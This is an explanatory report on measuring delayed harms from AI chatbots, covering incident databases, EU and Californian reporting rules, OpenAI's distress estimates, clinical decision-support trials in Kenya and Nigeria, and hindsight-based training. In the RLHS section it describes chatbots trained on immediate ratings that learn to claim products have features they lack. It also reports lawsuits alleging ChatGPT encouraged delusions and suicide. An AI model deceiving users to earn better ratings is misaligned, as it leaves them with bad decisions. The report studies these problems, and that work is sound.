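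To turn a count into a rate, researchers also need a denominator, the number of people who used the chatbot. Suppose one chatbot has 40 recorded incidents and another has 10:

chatbot A: 40 ÷ 400 million users = 0.1 per million

chatbot B: 10 ÷ 20 million users = 0.5 per million

Chatbot A has four times as many incidents as chatbot B but a fifth of the incident rate. Comparing the rates is fair only if the same share of harms is reported for both, and B's users may just complain more. Some of the harms would also have happened without either chatbot. An empty record is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe, because the rule of three applies only when researchers check every user for harm.

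### What the public databases count

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions that the main public incident collections use. The AI Incident Database, a website where anyone can submit a report, includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD's monitor, which searches reputable news media, includes events that led to harm, such as injury, damage to health or a violation of human rights, but leaves out near misses. The same event can therefore appear in one collection and not the other.

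A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". This definition does not cover emotional dependence that builds up in private over a year.

Slow harms are also hard to fit into a report form. The European Commission's template has fields for the dates an incident began, ended and was detected. A student who lets a chatbot do their algebra homework for two years may learn far less, but could not give a start date for the harm.

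Sidhu and colleagues also list an unsolved counting problem. If one version of a chatbot contributes to 50 crises, a database could record one incident, which wouldn't show how many people were involved, or 50, which may make a single fault look like 50. Totals from different databases aren't comparable unless they all count the same way.

Collections of incident reports are much better at showing that a type of harm exists than at showing how common it is. One well-documented case is enough to prompt a company to test for something it had overlooked.

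### What companies must report by law

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to monitor their systems after release (Article 72) and report serious incidents to national authorities (Article 73). The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists detecting risks early and enabling quick action among the aims of the reporting duty.

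Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

It is less clear whether Articles 72 and 73 have also been delayed. The law firm White & Case's commentary *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a delay to most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, but the two articles are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus* lists them as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI covered by certain EU product laws. However, Chapter III also contains the test for whether a system is high-risk. If the delay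 covers that test, the reporting duty may have little practical effect before December 2027.

General-purpose chatbots are not usually high-risk systems under the Act, so a different duty matters more for them. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

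In the United States, California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Sidhu and colleagues set out the thresholds and deadlines:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
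| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or after loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |

New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of a reportable incident. An earlier version tied reporting to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused a billion dollars in damage.

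The American definitions leave out nearly all the harms that the studies of chatbot users looked for. If someone died by suicide after months of talking with a chatbot, the death would normally fit none of California's categories, because nobody stole the model, lost control of it or caused a catastrophe. In the EU, the same death could count as a serious incident, and so might a psychiatric emergency. But a year of growing loneliness, the loss of a skill or a disastrous decision to quit a job would probably not count in either place, however many people were affected.

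Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. Supporters argue that authorities could then spot harms that seem trivial individually but are serious together. Critics object that handling so many more reports would burden both companies and authorities, especially if people must read each one. A wider reporting requirement would also do little about harms that nobody has noticed or connected to a chatbot.

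### OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users

Companies have the denominator that public databases lack, because they know how many people use their product. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
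| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations after GPT-5's release in August 2025. They equate 0.07% of users with 560,000 people, which implies 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some users belong in more than one row of the table, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

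OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that they may change materially. Its system accepts some false alarms so as to miss fewer real cases, which is risky with rare signs, as it was in Sharma and colleagues' counts. OpenAI published neither the share of flagged users who were wrongly flagged nor the share of real cases that it missed. If 0.07% is simply the share of users flagged, very different situations could produce it:

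0.14% real cases × 50% detected + no false alarms = 0.07%

0.02% real cases × 100% detected + 0.05% false alarms = 0.07%

The first line would mean about 1.1 million people a week and the second 160,000.

The estimates also describe a single week. The share over a year could range from 0.07%, if the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, to about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%), if different people do each week. OpenAI would have to follow the same users over time to find out where the yearly share falls in this range, and whether the affected users were getting better or worse.

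The estimate could also miss people at risk. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the danger, because 5–15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Many of these people would show no sign of psychosis in an ordinary week, but constant validation from a chatbot might still affect them.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies by 65% in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80% in conversations that suggested emotional reliance. These figures measure ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to the users. The psychiatrists and psychologists who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another on what counted as a good reply 71–77% of the time.

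Some dangers become visible only over many messages or conversations. In a post about recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI calls detecting these dangers a difficult, long-term challenge. The work it describes covers self-harm and harm to others, but not growing dependence.

### Crisis cases and lawsuits

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI estimates that 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, more than 11,000 times the number the Times found.

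Neither figure measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI's estimate includes people who were already ill, some of whom may have received good advice. The newspaper could count only people whose stories reached its reporters, so a rate based on its count (50 cases among 800 million users, or one in 16 million) would mostly reflect how many cases journalists can find. The true number is probably between the two figures, but that range is too wide to show whether one version of ChatGPT is safer than another.

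The individual cases are more useful for understanding how harm develops. The effects lasted a few hours for some people and weeks or months for others. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, talked with ChatGPT about suicide before his death in April 2025. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a weakness that tests of single replies could easily miss. By October, it had built a test from long conversations in which failure was especially likely, and it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

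OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025 and, a year later, more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. In the suits that Bernard and Hendrix describe, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

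Lawsuits can reveal evidence that other records lack, such as complete conversations and a company's internal messages. But they are more likely to follow severe harms with an identifiable victim, such as a death. Someone who has gradually stopped seeing friends is unlikely to look for a lawyer or find one.

### Failures that set off no alarm

Companies monitor their systems automatically, but many failures look like normal operation. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 public incidents and classified 19 (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

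Air Canada's customer service chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The software worked normally and its reply was fluent, so nothing prompted the airline to check the reply. A tribunal in British Columbia later held Air Canada liable.

None of the four infrastructure failures in the sample was silent, since a crashed server produces error messages. Eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures were silent. All five failures of the evaluation process were also silent, but Bajaj defines that category as silent. The median time to detection ranged from two hours for infrastructure failures to 30 days for evaluation failures.

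The 53% figure is only a rough guide. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer checked 20 of them and agreed on the type of failure in every case, but the check did not cover whether the failures were silent. The sample comes from court documents, regulators' files, academic papers, company reports and the press, and includes some systems that are not language models. Companies may fix failures that set off an alarm before the public hears of them, which would make silent failures look more common than they are. But the sample also can't include undiscovered failures, which are all silent, and this would make silent failures look less common than they are.

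Other evidence suggests that automatic monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Some silent failures are easy to prevent in principle. Air Canada could have used software to check its chatbot's answers against its fare rules. Bajaj distinguishes these failures from those that no signal available to the system could reveal. Many delayed outcomes are of the second kind. For example, a chatbot's servers don't record whether a former employee found another job, so a better alarm can't detect that outcome unless the company collects the data.

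Pooling incident reports from different tasks can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in any one of them. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses the same model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from appointments and write discharge instructions. In each task, the model occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely to attract attention. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the omissions occur when the input is very long.

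A hypothetical example shows why this works. Suppose each task normally has two such errors a month, and one month each has four. If errors occur independently, a single task would have four or more by chance in about 14% of months, so its count alone would not cause alarm. Across all three tasks, the hospital would expect six errors and see 12. A total of 12 or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of months.

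Rao and colleagues found wider gaps in how organisations monitor AI. They divide monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and whether it has large-scale effects on human well-being. How people interact with AI came up more often in the workshops than in the 87 papers they reviewed, which they suggest could be because researchers have neglected it. Changes in reliance and dependence would fall mainly into this category. Workshop participants also said that monitoring lacks standards, and some did not know what to do when a monitor found something unusual.

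### A weekly review of a maternal-health assistant

Waiting for complaints is risky even in medicine, which has long experience of tracking harm. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and their colleagues, argues that user complaints and sentinel events (serious events that trigger an investigation) are unlikely to be enough for monitoring generative AI. It recommends that organisations also look for problems before anyone reports harm.

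Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe MATRI, a WhatsApp service in India that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies in English, Hindi and Assamese. When a message suggests danger, such as heavy bleeding, the service sends a reply written by experts that urges the woman to seek care. For routine questions, a language model writes an answer based on approved medical guidelines.

Before release, the team tested MATRI on 450 messages, 270 of which described a problem that needed care the same day or immediately. It missed 31 of these, or 11.5%. Most of the missed cases needed same-day care, but four were immediate emergencies. It also raised 24 false alarms among the 180 routine messages. Lowering the threshold for a warning would catch more emergencies but send more healthy women to hospital.

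The service went live in January 2026, and the team reviews its conversations every week:

1. They remove duplicates and set aside greetings, acknowledgements and other messages without a real question.
2. They sort the remaining messages by form and topic. A fragment such as "since yesterday" may make sense only alongside an earlier message.
3. They look for missed emergencies, unnecessary warnings and cases in which the safeguards worked properly.
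4. They look for technical faults, such as wrong calculations, slow replies, failure to find the right guideline or failure to use what the woman said earlier.
5. They record recurring patterns, save examples and recommend changes.

Finding missed emergencies requires reading messages that did not trigger a safety reply. In an earlier check on 781 real questions, MATRI sent 17 safety replies, and experts judged 15 of them appropriate. Checking only those 17 replies could not reveal an emergency among the other 764 questions.

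The team does not use the weekly review to estimate how safe MATRI is. Reviewers changed their procedure as they discovered new problems, so recorded faults might have risen only because reviewers were looking for more of them. Clinicians also did not confirm the risk labels. Removing duplicates makes the review faster, but if 40 women asked the same question and got the same bad answer, the number of examples would no longer show how many were affected.

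Clinicians could label a fixed random sample to provide a rate, but the sample would need to be large. Suppose 2% of real messages need urgent care and MATRI still misses 11.5% of them. A weekly sample of 1,000 messages would contain about 20 urgent cases, and MATRI would miss two or three of them on average. About one week in 11 would show no misses by chance, so a single good week would not mean the service had improved. Clinicians could review more of the messages most likely to be urgent, then weight the results to represent all messages.

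The team also randomly assigned users to MATRI or to an older question-answering system. Over 14 days, the 14,961 people assigned to MATRI sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages per person as the 15,038 assigned to the older system. Jha and colleagues point out that greater use does not show that users' knowledge, behaviour or health improved. They plan to study those outcomes later.

To learn whether a missed warning led to harm, researchers would have to find out what happened to the woman and her baby. That information is usually in a hospital's records, while the conversation is on a technology company's servers. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues identify this separation as an obstacle to tracking health outcomes, and linking the two sets of data raises privacy and technical problems. The randomised groups would make the effort more worthwhile, because researchers could compare births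 and complications between women who used MATRI and women who used the older system.

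## Grading the work after its results are known

Much of what language models produce leaves no record of how it turned out. A hospital's records may show whether a patient recovered, but nobody records whether a research idea led to results or whether the next programmer could work with a piece of code. To find out, researchers can have people use the output and then grade it a second time.

In this two-stage design, graders first score how good an output, such as a research proposal, looks on paper. Other people then carry it out, and graders score the result. Ideally, human outputs go through both stages as a control group, and none of the graders know whether a model or a person produced the original. Graders may be stricter about finished work than about proposals, and the change in the human scores shows how much stricter. If the model's scores fall further, graders had overrated its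 outputs compared with the human ones.

Researchers should also choose at random which outputs people carry out. When people choose for themselves, they act on the advice that looks good and ignore the rest, so only that advice would be graded again once its results are known.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

In an earlier study, experts judged a model's research ideas to be more novel than those of human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the model's ideas also led to better research. Both sets of ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as factual accuracy and social bias. Each of 43 researchers chose topics they knew, received a random anonymous idea on one of them and had three months to carry it out. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 24 of the ideas, and people wrote the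 other 19.

The participants spent 103 hours on average running experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Afterwards, 58 expert reviewers read the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. They used the same four ten-point measures as the experts who had judged the proposals:

| Measure | Model ideas, before and after | Change | Human ideas, before and after | Change |
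|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments, but lower on all four afterwards. The drop in scores was significantly larger for the model's ideas on every measure.

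It is less certain that the model's ideas ended up worse. When Si and colleagues used one average score per idea, none of the differences was significant. When they counted all 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, but not on novelty. Counting reviews separately overstates the certainty, because the four or five reviews of one project all depend on how that project turned out. With 19 ideas in one group and 24 in the other, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.87 standard deviations or more, by the formula *n* = 16 ÷ *d*².

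The team argues that comparing changes gives a clearer result because it removes differences in quality between ideas. But the early and late scores were only weakly correlated in most cases, so subtracting one from the other removes little and may even add noise. The changes differ so clearly mainly because they combine the model's early lead with its later deficit. For effectiveness:

early lead + later deficit = 1.17 + 0.66 = 1.83

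The weak correlation also suggests that the early scores did not predict well which individual ideas would succeed. For the model's ideas, excitement scores from before the experiments had a moderate negative correlation with those from afterwards.

Reviewers of the proposals had to guess whether a method would work, and some made their praise conditional on good results. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals rarely mentioned.

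Some of the model's plans were also impractical. Six of its ideas called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge a model's answers. The participants replaced these studies with automatic scoring to save time and money. In one case, a reviewer of the proposal had found the planned study exciting, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised its absence. None of the human ideas needed this change. Even without these six ideas, the scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas.

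Careless work is unlikely to explain the fall. Participants spent less time on the model's ideas than on the human ones, an average of 94 hours compared with 113, but reviewers gave the code in both groups the same average rating and found the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas.

Far more capable models have since superseded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these scores are a poor guide to the ideas of current models. Judging an idea from its description may remain difficult, however. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a blind comparison of 26 pairs, each containing an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge who read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs. Some of those rewrites might have been better ideas, which only testing could show, so ten out of 26 is not an error rate.

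### Code that other people have to change

Code can pass every test when it is written and still be hard to change a year later. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that accumulates from such code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies technical debt in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers identified these projects by a file of instructions for Cursor and compared them month by month with 1,380 similar projects without one.

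This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the changes in two groups. Suppose that software finds 100 possible faults in a typical project of either kind. The number then rises to 150 in projects that adopt Cursor and to 115 in the others:

effect of adopting Cursor = 150 ÷ 115 − 1 ≈ 30%

After projects adopted Cursor, warnings from software that inspects code for faults rose by 30% relative to the comparison projects. Code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to understand, rose by 42%. Both increases lasted. Developers also added three to five times as much code in the first month, but that gain disappeared after two months.

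Much of the increase in warnings probably came from having more code. Once He and colleagues accounted for the size of each project, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, although complexity was still 9% higher. The added complexity does not fully explain why the gain in speed disappeared, since the team estimates that complexity would have had to increase roughly threefold to cancel the gain. Some developers may have tired of Cursor and stopped using it, which the instruction file would not show.

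The teams chose whether to adopt Cursor. A team might adopt it just as it starts an ambitious new feature, which would make the project larger and more complex even without Cursor. Matching projects on their past activity reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) had developers extend code that others had written with or without an AI assistant. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application. In the second, 75 new developers, most of them professionals, each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the rest. This difference was not significant, with a 95% interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code. The quality of the extended code did not differ significantly either.

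The trial could have missed a moderate effect. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 developers in the second phase, but only a third of the 225 assigned to it submitted a working solution. If tangled code made some of the others give up, the completion times do not reflect this. About half of the participants across the two phases also took breaks, so the team replaced many of the recorded times with participants' own estimates.

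The first phase was not randomised, because the team let people who preferred AI use it. That group included more beginners in the programming language, which alone could have made its code worse. An analysis that adjusted for skill also found no clear effect. The lead author works for CodeScene, the company behind one of the quality scores, but the completion times do not depend on that score.

The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. He and colleagues waited months but still graded the code itself, using its complexity as a proxy for how hard people would find it to work with. They acknowledge that such scores were designed for human-written code and may not suit AI-generated code. Borg and colleagues measured that difficulty directly, but only for adding one feature. Their interval also includes a slowdown of 38 minutes, or 22% of the control group's median time, so AI-assisted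 code could be noticeably harder to extend.

The amount of code differed too. In the trial, the typical AI user added 123 lines and the typical developer without AI added 166, so most AI-assisted solutions were not unusually long. Cursor, by contrast, led to a burst of new code. It could also edit many files at once, while the trial participants mostly used tools that complete code or answer questions.

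Both studies predate current coding agents, which do much more of the work themselves. A new trial could have agents write the first version of a program, then randomly assign developers to extend either that version or an older one written by humans. Some developers should have an agent and others should not, because an agent may easily extend code that a person cannot follow, but the person will still need to understand it when the agent fails. To find out whether programmers lose their own skills, researchers need separate tests in which people who have used the model work without it.

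### Better records in Kenyan clinics

In medicine, the patient's later health can provide a second grade. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship instead of a full medical degree. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit. A green signal means no concern, yellow offers advice and red warns of a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge a red warning but can ignore its advice.

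Penda and OpenAI, which funded the research, gave a random half of the officers access to the tool in early 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compares the two groups over nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors graded a random sample of the records without knowing which officers had the tool. The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the records of officers who had it.

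Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the group with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered, so the calls could have missed a real benefit or harm.

The doctors' grades might partly reflect better notes rather than better care. By the end of the study, officers with the tool typically wrote about 600 characters per visit, and the others about 490. A longer note may explain a decision that a shorter one leaves unexplained, even if both patients receive the same treatment. GPT-4.1's grades showed a larger reduction in treatment errors than the doctors' grades did, 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had already checked the notes while the officers wrote them.

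The doctors also often disagreed with one another. Their agreement on whether a record contained a treatment error was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would not by itself favour either group, but agreement this low means that any single grade was uncertain.

Patients' reports can also be misleading. Of the patients who had received medicines the doctors judged inappropriate, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some people may want an antibiotic they do not need and be satisfied when they get it, so counting how many patients go elsewhere could reward bad prescribing.

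*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that used a stricter measure. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two doctors independently reviewed each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the doctors knew which group a patient was in.

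Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the control group. After the team adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the clinics did not contribute equally to the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI Consult group but only 9% of the control group. If its patients were unusually ill, they would raise the AI Consult group's failure rate even if the tool had no effect.

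Doctors who graded 2,000 of the records again preferred those from the AI Consult group. These records had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Both studies found better records but no clear improvement in patients' health.

The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, but their best estimate of the fall was only half that, or five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, using the trial's allowance for similarities between patients of the same officer. Detecting differences in deaths and hospital admissions, which are rarer, would take more than 100,000. Michigan Public (2026) describes a child whom a clinician named Njeri would have sent home if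 she had not used AI Consult. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. A trial of this size could miss a benefit to a few patients like him.

Care may also have changed less than the notes did. The trial found no significant difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or drugs for malaria, or in how often they started treatment for high blood pressure. However, these comparisons covered few patients, and officers with the tool reduced spending on antibiotics by about 15 cents per patient.

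### Grading by doctors who saw the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who only read the notes with doctors who had also examined the patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers saw each patient and drafted a plan for tests and treatment, then read a language model's comments and could revise the plan. A doctor then examined the same patient independently, took over their care, and later graded the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The team also tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia.

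The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the comments helpful. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The revised plans left out some malaria tests that came back negative, but added unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. The revised plans did not detect significantly more cases of the three conditions.

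A note contains only what the health worker noticed and wrote down. If the worker overlooks a symptom, the model cannot take it into account, and a doctor who reads the note has no reason to suspect anything is missing. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much this missing information mattered by giving the model the symptoms the physician had recorded. The model's comments improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', so missing information was only part of the problem.

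The physicians' opinions are not a perfect standard either, but the laboratory results are independent of them and also show little benefit from the model. For ethical reasons, nobody treated patients according to the health workers' plans, so the study shows whether the plans were sound but not whether following them would have improved patients' health.

### Making the second grade fair

Before they see any results, researchers need to define the end point, which is what counts as a result and when they will record it. To evaluate a chatbot's advice on leaving a job, they might record whether the person has paid work six months later. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that their end point, 14 days after the visit, may have come too early to capture all the benefits of fewer errors. Similarly, a research idea that needs a year of work might look like a failure after three months.

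Graders who can guess which outputs came from a model may favour or penalise them. Removing names may not hide the source, since AI Consult also made the notes longer. Researchers can ask graders to guess the source and check whether they do better than chance. The order in which graders see the outputs can also reveal the source. For the first few weeks in Kano, physicians always saw the unassisted plan first because of a software error. The team fixed the error and left the 169 affected patients out of its analysis of the physicians' grades.

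Using the same scale at both stages lets researchers measure how far the early grade was off. Si and colleagues did this and found that the model's ideas lost 1.98 points overall. The Kenyan studies have no comparable figure, because doctors graded errors in the records while patients reported whether they had recovered. The doctors could grade the records again after learning what happened, but knowing the outcome could bias the second grade. Patients can recover despite a bad decision or get worse after a good one, so each outcome is weak evidence about the decision, and researchers should compare averages over many cases.

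It is also important to separate the model's contribution from the user's. An invented example shows why the final outcome is not enough. Suppose AI Consult gives useful advice in 20% of visits, officers follow it half the time, and following it prevents a treatment failure in 5% of those cases:

20% × 50% × 5% = 0.5%, or five fewer failures per 1,000 visits

Doubling either the share of visits with useful advice or the share of advice that officers follow would double the benefit. Evaluators would not be able to tell from the failure rate alone which of the two needs improvement.

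In the Kenyan trial, doctors rated about 92% of a sample of red warnings as safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed another 57.3%. This suggests using the tool better might help more than improving the model. In Kano, the model's recommendations were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's tests and prescriptions as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Persuading them to follow more of the advice would probably not have helped.

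In the first Kenyan study, Penda also ran AI Consult silently in the control group, recording warnings that officers never saw. By the end of the study, about 40% of visits in the control group finished with an unresolved red warning, compared with 20% of visits where officers could see the warnings. Because the same model ran in both groups, the difference shows how much seeing its warnings changed the officers' notes.

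Abaluck and colleagues separated the health workers' contribution from the model's by collecting each worker's plan before and after the model's comments. But people may improve a plan just by looking at it again. A control group that revised its plans without comments would show how much of the change was due to the model.

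## Training models on outcomes that arrive late

Grading an output again after its results are known shows how far the first grade was off. A developer could also use the later grade as a reward signal, so that training favours replies that turned out well over replies that merely looked good. Researchers have tried versions of this with simulated consequences, engagement and public events, but none of these projects trained a model on what later happened in its users' lives.

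### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two values that a rating might reflect. Foresight value is the utility, or benefit, that the user expects at the end of the conversation. Hindsight value is the utility given what happens:

foresight value = sum over outcomes of (probability in the user's mind × utility)

hindsight value = sum over outcomes of (actual probability × utility)

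In symbols, with *s* for a possible state of the world and *U(s)* for the utility of the user's choice in that state:

F = Σ b(s) × U(s)

H = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here *b* is what the user believes after the conversation, and *P* comes from the world or from a model of it. Once the outcome is known, its probability under *P* is 1.

A chatbot can raise hindsight value only by helping the user make a better choice. It can raise foresight value in the same way, but also by making the user too optimistic.

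In one of the team's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. The team scores a purchase as −1 if the product lacks the required feature and buying nothing as 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best choice scores 1. Suppose a false claim that two of the televisions have 8K leaves the customer 90% sure of it:

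| Chatbot's reply | Customer's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Two of them have 8K | Buys the cheaper of the two | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 |

If customers rate the conversation before the television arrives, training rewards the false claim. Collecting more of these ratings would not help, because the customers are accurately reporting what they expect.

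### Simulating the consequences first

Exposing people to bad purchases just to collect ratings would be slow and ethically doubtful. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS):

1. A language model playing a customer asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see all their features, but the customer cannot.
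2. The simulated customer buys one of them or leaves.
3. Another language model, the world model, predicts the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K.
4. A simulated judge compares two such shopping trips, including their outcomes, and picks the more satisfactory one.
5. Training makes the chatbot's replies more like those in the preferred trips.

For comparison, the team also trained chatbots on immediate feedback, which leaves out step 3.

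The world model must predict the outcome without access to the conversation. Otherwise, the chatbot's false claim that a television has 8K might lead the world model to describe a delighted customer watching films in 8K, and the claim would earn a reward again. Without the conversation, the world model can still be wrong, but the chatbot's claims cannot make its prediction more favorable.

The world model's mistakes can still distort training. If it wrongly simulated every expensive television as having 8K, training would reward the chatbot for steering customers towards expensive ones. In the team's test, a weaker world model did only a little worse. A small chatbot trained on immediate feedback had an average utility of −0.71. Training with a much larger world model raised this to 0.18, and using the chatbot's own base model as the world model raised it to 0.12.

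Keeping the conversation out of the world model's predictions is easy in a shop, where a product's features decide whether it is suitable. It would be much harder for the question about leaving a job. Predicting how a resignation would turn out would require information about the user's savings, skills and family situation, and the world model may have no source for this except the conversation. Even what the user writes there may reflect the chatbot's encouragement.

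### What 200 shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained with hindsight simulation. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the chatbot twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the team used that choice to measure regret.

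| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained with hindsight simulation (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings differed by 0.05 points, about a third of the standard error of that difference, which is too little to tell the chatbots apart. Their hindsight ratings differed by more than one point, because people who had used the first chatbot lowered their ratings sharply once they learned what they had bought.

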